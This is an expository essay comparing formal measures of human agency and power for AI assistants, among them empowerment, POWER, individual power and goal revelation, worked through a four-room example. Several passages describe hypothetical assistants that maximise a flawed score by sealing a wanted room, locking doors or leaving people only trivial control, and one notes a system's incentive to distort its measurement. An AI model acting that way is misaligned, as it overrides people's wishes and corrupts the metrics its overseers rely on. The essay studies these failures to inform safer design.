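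Costella thinks that people's actual preferences contain enough information if we use them to ask a different question. In her view, freedom is valuable partly because people express what they care about by rejecting alternatives, and an option can contribute to this even if it is not their favourite. Her approach avoids having to decide which preferences are reasonable, but it still requires a view about why freedom matters, and self-expression is only one possible answer.

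A measure that ignores the value of options therefore tends towards counting them, while one that uses value needs a source for it. Counting isn't strictly necessary, since we could say that one set offers more freedom than another only if it contains everything in the other set plus something else. By this rule, locking three of the four rooms reduces freedom. However, the assistant can't use the rule to choose between three cupboards and a library with a garden, and a utility function has to assign a number to every outcome.

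The same pattern appears in AI research. Heitzig and Potham require that a person's power depend only on how attainable her possible goals are, not on what those goals are. In their measure, someone who can choose among $k$ goals and be sure of attaining any of them has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. A person who can be sure of reaching any of four rooms therefore has 2 bits, and a person who can reach only one has 0. But the measure is only as neutral as its list of possible goals. If the list contained a separate goal for each of ten identical rooms, every copy she could reach would add to her power.

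### What perfect information would leave open

We can separate conceptual from technical questions by asking whether unlimited data and computing power would answer them. Estimating how often a door sticks is a technical problem that a system could solve by watching the door. Adding up a score over billions of possible futures is a problem of computation, and Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge the computational burden of modelling the future agency of many people. Training a system to pursue the chosen measure is also a technical problem.

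Three questions would remain even if engineers solved all of these problems. The first is which options count, and whether near-copies, trivial options and options that someone else could take away should count fully. The second is whose values decide what an option is worth. The third is what to compare the person's situation with. Bob is less free than he was before the ban, but he may be no less free than people in a country that never had a medical school.

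Perfect data about a person would include her informed values, but we could use those values to answer all three questions only if we had already decided that they should be the standard. An assistant could know her present preferences, her informed values and the preferences of every reasonable person in her position, and these might still conflict over the locked rooms. Perfect data would not resolve the disagreement about what "reasonable" means, though it would remove the practical difficulty that Costella finds in Binder's proposal, because the assistant would know how the options rank under each of the person's values.

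Better proofs would not help either. Gekker and Piggins used much the same method as Pattanaik and Xu, but they considered someone who neither controls which dish she gets from a menu nor knows the odds. They replaced monotonicity with an axiom that adding an unfamiliar dish makes her worse off. Together with their other axioms, this implies that the best menu is the one with the fewest unfamiliar dishes, regardless of its size. Both theorems are correct, so to choose between them we have to decide which assumptions describe what we want to protect.

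In practice, technical limits influence these decisions. Heitzig and Potham concentrate on aspects of power that a robot could reliably infer from its model of the world, such as which actions lead to which states, and do not try to capture every subtle aspect. They also note that conceptions based on fundamental freedoms require a deep understanding of meaning and a list of fundamental capabilities that is hard to compile. These difficulties are a good reason to build a system with a simpler measure, but they do not show that the simpler measure captures what people would mind losing.

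### Does agency need a single definition?

There may be no single correct definition of agency. Philosophers use the term "natural kind" for a category that reflects how the world itself is divided, such as a chemical element. Agency may be more like "weed", a useful label that depends on our purposes.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that once we know all the facts about how someone's body and mind continue over time, there is no further fact about whether she is still the same person. Likewise, once we know which rooms someone can reach, who could stop her and how she came to want room 1, there may be no further fact about how much agency she has. The conceptions of Sen, Pettit and Frankfurt would then describe different things worth caring about, and researchers could use whichever rough measure suited the task.

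This view is plausible. People protected one another's freedom long before anyone had axioms for it, and the four-room example also partly supports the view. OPEN leaves the person with at least as much agency as DELIVER under all four conceptions, so just counting rooms would be enough to reject DELIVER. Many real losses of agency may be just as clear.

But we still have to choose a measure, even if we give up on a single correct definition. If agency is a loose collection of things, someone has to decide which of them an AI system should protect and what to do when they conflict. An assistant that refused to reduce any of them could not accept the key in exchange for two useful rooms, even if the person wanted that trade.

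How good a measure of agency must be also depends on how the system uses it. An assistant that uses a count of rooms only to rule out drastic losses will rarely make a serious mistake. If it tries to make the count as large as possible, it has a reason to fill the building with cupboards that count as rooms.

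## Can agency be measured by the outcomes a person can bring about?

Counting a person's options does not measure how reliably she can get them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of how far an agent's actions determine what happens next. They wanted one quantity that any animal or robot could try to increase, whatever its body and surroundings, and did not have AI assistants in mind. In their view, sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person because each gives the agent more options. They also mention the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players began to value "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

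Klyubin and colleagues used information theory, the mathematics of communication, and treated an agent's actions as a message sent and the later state of the world as the signal received. An action made a difference if an observer could work out from the outcome what the agent did. They did not simply count actions, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

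### How much an outcome reveals about a choice

Suppose the person in the corridor picks one of the four rooms at random, and an observer who does not know her choice sees where she ends up. Identifying one of four equally likely choices takes two yes-or-no questions, so the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Under OPEN, the observer finds her in a room nine times out of ten and then knows which one she chose. One time in ten she is still in the corridor, and the observer learns nothing about which door she tried. On average the observer gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits.

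This average reduction in uncertainty is the mutual information between her action $A$ and the resulting state $S$:

$$I(A;S) = \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s \mid a')}.$$

Here $p(a)$ is the chance that she takes action $a$, and $p(s \mid a)$ is the chance that this action leads to state $s$. The fraction compares how likely $s$ is after action $a$ with how likely it is overall. If her actions don't affect which state results, every fraction is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and so is the mutual information.

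Mutual information depends on how she actually behaves. If she always walked to room 1, the observer would know her choice in advance and learn nothing, even if all four doors worked perfectly. To measure what she could do, Klyubin and colleagues use the channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can produce. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of $n$ actions to what the agent perceives $n$ steps later:

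$$\mathfrak{E}_t = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n; S_{t+n}).$$

The maximum scores the agent's situation and does not predict that she will walk about at random. She may also have options that she would be foolish to use. For example, an agent that maximises its own empowerment might want the ability to jump off a cliff but would not jump.

When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart. Four doors that reliably lead to four different rooms give 2 bits, and doubling the number of doors and rooms adds another bit. Empowerment then ranks situations in the same order as counting does. Like the count, it rises when identical copies of a room are added, provided that the state records which copy the agent is in. But empowerment improves on counting when chance is involved. If every door led to a random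 room, she could still end up in any of the four, but her empowerment would be 0.

The corridor is an erasure channel, in which a message either arrives intact or disappears. If a door opens with probability $p$, the mutual information is $p$ times the uncertainty about her choice. This uncertainty is greatest, at 2 bits, when she chooses all four rooms equally often.

| Assistant's choice | Chance that she gets her present wish | Her empowerment |
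|---|---|---|
| STATUS QUO | 0.5 | 1.0 bit |
| DELIVER | 1 | 0 bits |
| OPEN | 0.9 | 1.8 bits |

DELIVER scores 0 because she ends up in room 1 whatever she does. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would repair the doors.

### Raising someone else's empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues had an agent's own empowerment in mind, but *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) suggested that a robot could also choose its actions to increase a human's empowerment. Salge and Polani wanted general guidelines for robots that did not depend on words. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbid robots to harm people, but even lawyers argue about what "harm" means, and a robot perceives the world very differently from a person. Empowerment is a channel capacity, so calculating it requires only a model of which outcomes follow from which actions. Death and injury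 reduce a person's ability to act, so a robot that maintained her empowerment would have some reason to protect her, even without a concept of harm.

The robot affects the human's empowerment through the channel. If the robot acts by a policy $\pi_r$, the chance that her action $a_h$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$p(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r).$$

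The robot looks for the policy that gives this channel the greatest capacity. It calculates the capacity from her possible actions and their results, so it does not need to know her goal or predict what she will do.

In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser blocks a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because she can then walk past, and low when it stands right beside her and gets in her way. The robot had no instructions to block lasers or keep its distance. Salge and Polani also cite a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. The study is some evidence that empowerment captures something people care about.

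But an assistant that ignores a person's wishes can frustrate them. Suppose the assistant could make the doors of rooms 2, 3 and 4 work perfectly by sealing room 1 forever. If she walked towards room 1, she would stay in the corridor, which would be a fourth outcome she could reliably bring about. Her empowerment would be 2 bits, more than the 1.8 bits under OPEN, so the assistant would seal the only room she wants.

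Salge and Polani do not present empowerment as a complete account of ethical behaviour. They treat safety and compliance as secondary to a robot's main task, and suggest that secondary criteria could help it choose between actions that achieve the task equally well. Using empowerment only this way limits both the damage a flawed measure can do and the protection it can offer. In the four-room example, the assistant would still choose DELIVER and lock the doors, because DELIVER is more likely than OPEN to satisfy the person's present wish.

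### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case where maximising a person's empowerment leaves her unable to achieve anything she might want. She stands in a hub with four rooms, and each of her four possible goals is to reach a different room. Beside her is a board with seven switches that affect nothing else. At each of three steps, she can walk towards a room, flip one switch or wait.

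The assistant decides which of her actions work. It can either connect the switches and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches. Every action that works does so with certainty.

With the switches connected, she has eight distinguishable choices at each step, since she can flip one of the seven switches or leave them alone. (Walking towards a blocked room has the same effect as waiting.) Over three steps this gives $8^3 = 512$ different histories, so her empowerment is $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits, even though she cannot reach any of the rooms.

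With the rooms open, she can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step, and then she stays there. She can also wait in the hub throughout. That makes $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ histories and an empowerment of $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits. Only 2 of these bits come from which room she enters, and the rest come from when, if ever, she enters it. She can now achieve every goal with certainty, but an assistant that maximised her empowerment would still connect the switches, because they would give her 5.30 bits more.

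With $N$ goals, $m$ switches and $T$ steps, the two scores are

$$T \log_2(m+1) \quad \text{for the switches and} \quad \log_2(NT+1) \quad \text{for the rooms.}$$

Each extra step multiplies the number of switch histories by eight but adds only four room histories. Over 100 steps, the switch score would be 300 bits and the room score about 8.65 bits. Adding switches raises the switch score without changing the room score, so the gap between them has no upper limit. The switch score is higher over any number of steps whenever there are more switches than goals.

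These scores use the whole history of states, whereas Klyubin and colleagues' basic formula uses only what the agent perceives at the end. Using that formula would not fix the problem with empowerment, because the switches would still score higher. Within three steps she can produce 64 switch patterns, which is 6 bits, but she can end up in only five places, which is about 2.32 bits. The switches could never score more than 7 bits under that formula, however many steps she took, but adding switches would still widen the gap.

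The example proves only that the two measures can give different results, since it stipulates that the switches are useless and that the assistant cannot offer both the switches and the rooms. However, useless detail is common in the real world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that we care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. A powerful assistant with limited time would have many opportunities to give people control over such details instead of the outcomes they care about.

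Their simulations suggest that empowerment is a reasonable guide where such detail is absent. They generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which a person chose once among eight actions and each of the five outcomes was a possible goal. They ranked the states in each environment by empowerment and by a score that rises with the person's average chance of attaining a goal. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.58, so the rankings agreed on roughly 79% of pairs of states. The measures are also related in theory, since Heitzig and Potham prove that in a similar one-choice setting a perfectly rational person's empowerment never exceeds one version of their measure, individual power.

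### Mistakes, large menus and false beliefs

Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, so it describes a person who never makes mistakes, never feels overwhelmed and knows what each action does. Heitzig and Potham argue that an assistant maximising it would therefore offer people as many options as possible. It would also have no reason to ask for confirmation before obeying an irreversible command, since it would not consider that the command might be a mistake.

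Suppose an assistant can give someone a panel with any number of buttons, each with a different effect. Suppose also that she is 100 times as likely to press the button she wants as any one of the others. Adding buttons then makes her more likely to press a wrong one.

| Buttons | Chance that she presses the one she wants | Empowerment | Empowerment with slips counted as noise |
|---|---|---|---|
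| 10 | 92% | 3.32 bits | 2.65 bits |
| 30 | 78% | 4.91 bits | 3.05 bits |
| 100 | 50% | 6.64 bits | 2.35 bits |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9.97 bits | 0.47 bits |

The last column shows one possible repair, which is to start the channel at her intention instead of her finger. Her slips then reduce the capacity just as sticking doors do. The panel with 30 buttons now scores best of the four, and the panel with 1,000 is almost worthless. But the assistant now needs a model of how she behaves when she intends different things, and part of the appeal of empowerment was that it required no such model.

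Even then, only random mistakes would lower the score. Suppose the assistant repairs the four doors but secretly rearranges the corridor, so that walking towards room 1 takes her to room 2, walking towards room 2 takes her to room 3, and so on. Her empowerment is still 1.8 bits, because her direction determines her destination 90% of the time, but she will never reach the room she sets out for until she discovers the change.

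The same problem arises with real controls. Reddy, Levine and Dragan noted in a 2022 paper, cited by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, that randomly swapping the keys of an interface does not change how much information the user's commands carry about the next state. Reddy and colleagues therefore also rewarded a close connection between the situation and the user's commands, assuming that people give noisier commands when controls are unintuitive. This should help when confusion makes people erratic, but it would not help with someone who confidently presses the wrong key every time.

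False beliefs about what an assistant will do also make it harder for people to plan, so Heitzig and Potham want the assistant to make binding commitments. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to make them, because the calculation of empowerment leaves out what people expect.

### What counts as an outcome, and by when?

Empowerment depends on how finely we describe the world. Klyubin and colleagues use the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if we look only at which page is open at the end, but they differ if we also consider what the reader feels and sees while turning it.

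We can describe the four-room example in several ways. In one version, each room has two doorways and the state records which one she uses. In another, DELIVER carries her on a trolley with a dial that she can turn to any of eight settings, and the state records the setting.

| What the state records | STATUS QUO | DELIVER | OPEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether she is in room 1 | 0.32 bits | 0 bits | 0.76 bits |
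| Which room she is in, or the corridor | 1.0 bit | 0 bits | 1.8 bits |
| Her location and which doorway she used | 1.5 bits | 0 bits | 2.7 bits |
| Her location and the setting of the dial | 1.0 bit | 3.0 bits | 1.8 bits |

The first three descriptions change the scores but not their order. With the dial, DELIVER becomes the best choice, although she still has no say in where she goes. An assistant could therefore keep a good score while taking control of her life, as long as it left her something trivial to control.

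The modeller also has to identify a person's actions correctly. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, tested a system that followed an outside schedule. Its empowerment was 0, but modelling the schedule as the system's own choice raised the measured value to 1 bit. Likewise, an assistant that moved someone around on a timetable and treated the timetable as her choice would credit her with control she lacks.

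Empowerment also depends on the horizon, meaning how far ahead the calculation looks. If the person in the corridor could try the doors three times, her empowerment would be 1.75 bits under STATUS QUO and 1.998 under OPEN. OPEN's advantage would shrink from 0.8 bits to about 0.25, because a door that sticks half the time will probably open within three attempts. A long horizon can therefore hide the harm done by delay. But if an assistant's calculation looked only one step ahead, it would leave out later losses, such as those from locking every door tomorrow. In Salge and Polani's simulation, the robot has a reason to block the laser only when the person is close enough to walk past it.

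### Restricting what counts

Klyubin and colleagues wanted to describe outcomes using only what the agent itself can perceive. They imagine a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect of the firing, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, a 2024 primer on such measures, likewise counts only information that is both actionable and perceivable.

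This rule would exclude dust that nobody notices, but not the switches, which the person can see. Klyubin and colleagues accept such results in their own setting. They say that if an animal could produce a flash that it could see, evolution guided by empowerment would preserve this ability whether or not it was useful. The rule also excludes some things people care about, such as what happens to their children after they die. An assistant could also raise a person's score by sharpening her perception of trivial differences, without giving her any new power over the world.

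Another approach is to blur the description. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to what an agent senses, which keeps the capacity finite when states vary continuously. Differences much smaller than the noise then contribute almost nothing. But someone has to choose the noise level, and in this model halving it can add up to one bit for every independent feature. Noise also filters differences by size rather than importance, so it would hide the position of a speck of dust but still let a wall of large, useless switches add to the capacity.

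The most direct way to handle the toggle board example is to choose which features of the outcome count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future state that an agent seeks to control. If the sensor registers only the person's location, the connected switches score 0 bits and the open rooms keep their 3.70 bits, so the assistant opens the rooms.

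Choosing that sensor, however, required the modeller to know that she might want to be in a room and would never want to set a switch. For someone who used the switches to send messages, the same sensor would hide most of what she could do. The modeller therefore needs a good idea of which goals a person might have, even though the assistant still does not need to know which one she currently has.

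## Can agency be measured by the goals a person could attain?

A measure of agency can include possible goals directly, instead of using them only to decide which outcomes count towards empowerment. It then depends on how well the person would do at each goal if she pursued it.

### Averaging over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed a measure of this kind and called it POWER. They were studying AI systems, and wanted to know whether agents with very different objectives would tend to gain control over their surroundings. On a prominent view in philosophy, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. To put this view into mathematics, Turner and colleagues let each goal be a reward function $R$, which gives every state a number. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest discounted total reward that an agent starting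 in state $s$ can expect to collect. POWER averages this value over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and cannot change that. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps the score finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

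Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can pick either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two numbers. With four states to pick from, its POWER is 4/5.

We can apply this to the four-room example if we assume the person must walk towards a room and then stays wherever she ends up. Under OPEN, she gets the best of four rooms 90% of the time and the corridor otherwise, so her POWER is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. Under STATUS QUO, it is 0.65. Under DELIVER, it is 0.5, the same as for someone who never had a choice.

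POWER therefore counts DELIVER as a loss. However, like empowerment, its basic definition assumes that the agent always acts optimally. POWER also depends on which reward functions are averaged and how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues note that if the only reward function gives reward for being in a state that the agent can never leave, that state has the highest POWER.

### The chance of attaining one goal

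Heitzig and Potham use simpler goals, each of which is a set of states $g$. The person's goal-attainment capability $C^g(s)$ is the probability, discounted for delay, that she would attain $g$ from state $s$ if she pursued it:

$$C^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is not in } g \text{ and nothing happens after } s,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C^g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

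Here $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor, and the expectation assumes that she acts as someone pursuing $g$ would. Heitzig and Potham show that six axioms narrow the form of this recursion but do not fully determine it, and they use the simplest version the axioms allow.

We calculate a capability by working backwards from the last step. Suppose a door opens on half of her attempts and $\gamma_h$ is 0.9. With one attempt left, her capability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With two left, she either succeeds now or moves on to the one-attempt case, so her capability is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.45), or about 0.65. With three left, it is about 0.74.

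We keep the robot's policy fixed while we imagine her pursuing each goal in turn. Under DELIVER, her capability for room 3 is therefore 0, because the robot would carry her to room 1 even if she were trying to reach room 3.

### From capabilities to individual power

To get one number for the person's power, Heitzig and Potham combine her capabilities for all her possible goals. They impose seven axioms on the result:

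- Neutrality: only the capabilities matter, and not which goals they belong to.
- Monotonicity: power rises continuously with each capability.
- Independence: a goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which situation offers more power.
- Unreachable goals: adding a goal that she has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
- Reliability: power rises if a less attainable goal loses some capability and a more attainable one gains the same amount.
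- Delay: multiplying all capabilities by the same discount does not change how situations compare.
- Additivity: if two parts of the world do not interact, her power over both together is the sum of her power over each.

The first four axioms imply that power is an increasing function of a sum, $\sum_g f(C^g)$, with the same function $f$ for every goal. The reliability axiom implies that $f$ curves upwards. The delay axiom then makes $f$ proportional to the capability raised to an exponent, $C^\zeta$, and $\zeta$ must be greater than 1 because $f$ curves upwards.

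Additivity determines the outer function. If two parts of the world are independent, her chance of attaining a goal in each is the product of the two separate chances. The sum over all pairs of goals is then the product of two sums, and the logarithm turns this product into an addition. Measured in bits, individual power is

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The reliability axiom expresses a value judgement. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses an earlier version of the measure to compare someone who can choose between two certain outcomes with someone who can choose between two coin tosses. Each toss has two possible results, so the second person can attain each of four goals with probability 1/2. If $\zeta$ were 1, both people would score 2 inside the logarithm. With any larger $\zeta$, the person with the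 certain outcomes has more power.

The axioms do not determine how much larger than 1 the exponent $\zeta$ should be. Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$, mainly for reasons of symmetry. Suppose that exactly one of $k$ goals will come true. A person who can choose which one has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, and a person who faces a fixed result has 0 bits. If chance picks the result, with every goal equally likely whatever the person does, their power is $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$. With $\zeta = 2$ this is $-\log_2 k$, which is as far below 0 as the value for full control is above it.

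If every door in the corridor led to a random room, the person would have no influence and her power would be −2 bits. Carrying her to room 1 and locking the other rooms would raise her power to 0, although she would still have no influence. Heitzig and Potham interpret a fixed result as one where neither the person nor "nature" has any power, but this does not fit DELIVER, where the assistant decided the result.

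### A model of a fallible person

The probabilities behind each capability come from the robot's model of how the person behaves, which allows for mistakes. One common choice is a Boltzmann policy, in which she is more likely to pick actions that serve her goal better but sometimes picks worse ones. Heitzig and Potham also describe a mixed model, in which she sometimes follows habit and sometimes deliberates imperfectly. Her beliefs about what other people will do may also be wrong.

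For example, consider again the person who is 100 times as likely to press the button she wants as any one of the others. With $\zeta = 2$, she has 3.07 bits with a panel of 10 buttons, 4.17 with 30, 4.66 with 100 and 3.05 with 1,000. Adding buttons increases the total until her mistakes outweigh the extra choice. Of these four panels, the one with 100 buttons scores highest, even though she presses the right button on it only about half the time.

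A measure that includes human error is more realistic than one that assumes perfect choice, but it is only as good as its model of the person. In the 2025 version, the modelled person expects the robot to take the worst action its commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption "not for realism" but to give the robot a reason to make commitments.

### One certain room or four coin tosses

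For the four-room example, we take the rooms as the possible goals, set $\zeta = 2$, ignore discounting, and assume that the person always sets off for the room she wants.

| Assistant's choice | Capabilities for rooms 1 to 4 | Sum of squares | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| STATUS QUO | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 bits |
| DELIVER | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| OPEN | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.24 | 1.70 bits |

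This calculation leaves out Heitzig and Potham's requirement of "coverage", which means that every state belongs to at least one possible goal. With coverage, the corridor would belong to a goal too. She starts there, so she would already have attained that goal, and every sum would rise by 1. The scores would be 1, 1 and 2.08 bits, so the ranking would not change. The derivation from the axioms depends on coverage, which also guarantees that power is never negative. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop coverage, as we do here, because they do not want to count a goal as attained before anyone has acted. They accept that power then falls to minus infinity if a person cannot attain any goal.

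An assistant that maximised individual power would choose OPEN. But DELIVER gives her the same power as STATUS QUO, because one goal she is certain to attain counts as much as four she has an even chance of attaining. Suppose the assistant could not repair the doors, and had to satisfy her present wish as well as possible without leaving her with less power than if it did nothing. It would carry her to room 1 and lock the other three.

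The exact tie depends on the numbers in the example. Her power is $2 - \zeta$ bits under STATUS QUO and 0 under DELIVER for every $\zeta$. Locking the rooms is therefore a loss if $\zeta$ is below 2 and a gain if $\zeta$ is above 2. It is also a gain at $\zeta = 2$ if the doors stick slightly more than half the time. The argument from symmetry seems too weak to settle this question. Many people would rather have an even chance at whichever of four careers they chose than a guaranteed place in one that someone else picked, and would think the even chance left them freer.

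The trade-off follows from the reliability axiom. If a person has a 0.5 probability of attaining each of two goals, we can shift capability from one to the other until one is certain and the other impossible, and the axiom counts every step as a gain. This makes sense if reliability is what people lack, but it means that an assistant can make up for closing off one of a person's goals by making another more likely to be attained.

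The robot's choice can also depend on its model of the person. Suppose it believes that she is easily confused and sets off for the room she wants only half the time. Under OPEN each capability is then 0.45 and her power is −0.30 bits, so DELIVER scores higher. An assistant that underestimated people could therefore take away their choices while trying to increase their power.

### Goals that come true whatever she does

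Individual power depends on whether a person's goals would come true, not on whether she brings them about. Suppose a provider keeps her house warm, her fridge full, her bicycle working and her garden tidy, whatever she does. If these are her four possible goals, each has a capability of 1, and her individual power is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, the same as that of someone who can walk through any of four perfect doors. But her empowerment is 0, because her actions don't affect any of these outcomes.

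If the provider also painted the fence, and a painted fence were on the list of goals, the person's power would rise to 2.32 bits. An assistant that maximised individual power would therefore provide five things rather than open four perfect doors.

This result has some merit. A public health programme that wipes out a disease gives people something almost all of them want without their having to do anything. It would be strange to say that they had more agency when they could catch the disease. An assistant that aimed to make outcomes depend on people's actions might switch off automatic heating so that they had to light a fire.

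But these examples show that providing for people can benefit them or help them pursue other goals. A healthy person can work, travel and look after her children, and her capabilities for those goals already include this benefit. The service itself still leaves her with nothing to decide. If agency is the capacity to choose goals and bring them about, what happens must depend at least partly on her choices. She doesn't have to do the work herself, since automatic heating with a switch would also respond to her wishes.

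One way to build in this dependence is to allow only mutually exclusive goals. Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2025 that it might be natural to divide all outcomes into separate groups and treat each group as a goal. In the provider case, each of the four things can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. If each combination is a goal, the provider makes just one of them true, and her power is 0 bits. Someone who could switch each thing on or off would have 4 bits.

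Adding only the opposite of each goal would help much less. The eight goals would then form four pairs, such as a warm house and a cold house. The provider would still make four of the goals true, so she would keep her 2 bits, compared with 3 under full control.

Exclusive goals would not remove the tie between DELIVER and STATUS QUO, since the four rooms are already exclusive. Exclusive goals are also unlike most human goals. Someone who wants a warm house usually doesn't care about every other detail, and people can want several compatible things at once.

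### What her goal reveals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study the dependence on the person more directly. Suppose an observer does not know which of $N$ goals she has and thinks them all equally likely. Goal revelation is the mutual information between her goal and what happens, so it measures how much the observer learns by watching:

$$\mathbb{I}(G;\xi \mid s) = \mathbb{H}(G \mid s) - \mathbb{H}(G \mid \xi, s).$$

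Here $G$ is her goal and $\xi$ is the whole sequence of states. The observer's initial uncertainty, $\mathbb{H}(G \mid s)$, is $\log_2 N$ bits, and $\mathbb{H}(G \mid \xi, s)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing $\xi$. In the provider case, the same things happen whatever she wants, so goal revelation is 0. It is also 0 under DELIVER, but 1.0 bit under STATUS QUO and 1.8 bits under OPEN. By this measure, locking the three rooms is worse than doing nothing.

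The main theorem places goal revelation between individual power and empowerment:

$$B(s) \;\leq\; \mathbb{I}(G;\xi \mid s) \;\leq\; \mathbb{I}(A_h \to \xi \mid s) \;\leq\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

The last term, $\mathfrak{E}(s)$, is her empowerment over the whole sequence of states. The term before it, called directed information, is the information her actions actually carry into later states, given that she may react to what has happened so far. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all the ways she could act, so directed information cannot exceed it. The observer cannot learn more about her goal than her actions carry, because her goal affects the world only through her actions.

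The lower limit $B(s)$ rises with individual power whenever that power is positive. To derive the limit, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine that the observer guesses her goal by checking which goal came true. If she usually attains what she pursues, the guess is usually right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how much uncertainty can remain. With $\zeta = 2$, $B(s)$ is about 1.00 bit under OPEN and 0 under STATUS QUO and DELIVER.

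This guarantee holds only if no course of events satisfies two goals. Otherwise, the observer could not tell which one she was pursuing. The provider case does not meet this condition, so she can have 2 bits of individual power with no goal revelation.

For goals that overlap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another lower limit, which compares how often the pursued goal is met with how often a randomly chosen goal is met. In the provider case both rates are 100%, so the limit is 0. Under OPEN the rates are 90% and 22.5%, so the limit is about 1.50 bits. A company could estimate both rates from its records if it knew what users had been trying to do. The researchers recommend using the measure only for monitoring, because a system rewarded for its score would have an incentive to distort the measurement.

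Goal revelation also has a weakness, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate with a scrambled interface. Suppose a person has one of two possible goals. With the normal interface, she gets the one she pursues 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time the same failure occurs whichever goal she has. The scrambled interface swaps the two results, so 90% of the time she gets the goal she didn't want.

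| Interface | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining her goal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9 bits | 0.9 |
| Scrambled | 0.9 bits | 0 |

An observer who knows about the swap can identify her goal equally well in both cases. The proof covers any number of goals, so it also applies to the corridor where every door leads to a room other than the one she expects. No measure that stays the same when the goals swap labels can guarantee that she attains anything. Individual power does distinguish the interfaces if the robot's model includes her ignorance of the swap. Once she worked out what had happened, her capabilities would return to 0.9.

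### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also included goal revelation in their comparison of 1,000 random environments. The order predicted by the theorem held in all 50,000 states. Averaged across states, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits, and the lower limit was 0.274 bits.

Fully revealing the goal would have provided about 2.32 bits of information, because there were five equally likely goals. Most of the shortfall came from chance, since different actions often led to the same outcome. A small part arose because two goals required the same action in about a third of the states.

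The best state often depended on the measure. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the lower limit were in 41.8%. Two random choices among 50 states would match 2% of the time, so the measures have much in common. The differences in ranking were also usually small. On average, the state with the highest lower limit had higher goal revelation than about 96% of the others.

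These environments made it easy for the measures to agree, since they had no useless switches, scrambled interfaces, or overlapping goals like those in the provider case. The results suggest that the choice of measure matters even in favourable conditions, but we cannot tell from them how large the disagreements would be in realistic ones.

### Who chooses the list of goals?

Copies of a room are not the only way in which the list of goals can distort individual power. In the four-room example, we assumed that each goal was to be in one particular room. But a goal can be any set of states, and someone might be content with either of two rooms. Three reasonable-looking lists give very different scores:

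| Possible goals | STATUS QUO | DELIVER | OPEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each room separately (4 goals) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1.70 bits |
| Every combination of acceptable rooms (15 goals) | 1.91 bits | 3 bits | 3.60 bits |
| Only the combinations that include room 1 (8 goals) | 1 bit | 3 bits | 2.70 bits |

The list of 15 goals seems the most neutral because it leaves nothing out. Being in room 1 satisfies eight of those goals, so even with this list DELIVER is better than doing nothing. With the list of eight, DELIVER is the best option.

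Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the measure, by mistake or through manipulation, because some goals are broader than others or come in more variants. They propose instead making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But the modeller would still decide how finely to describe the states. If every history of states counted as a goal, the toggle board with its useless switches would score 9.19 bits and the open rooms only 4.81. Heitzig and Potham had themselves objected in 2025 that single-state goals were too specific for complex environments and would work poorly when the model of the world became more detailed.

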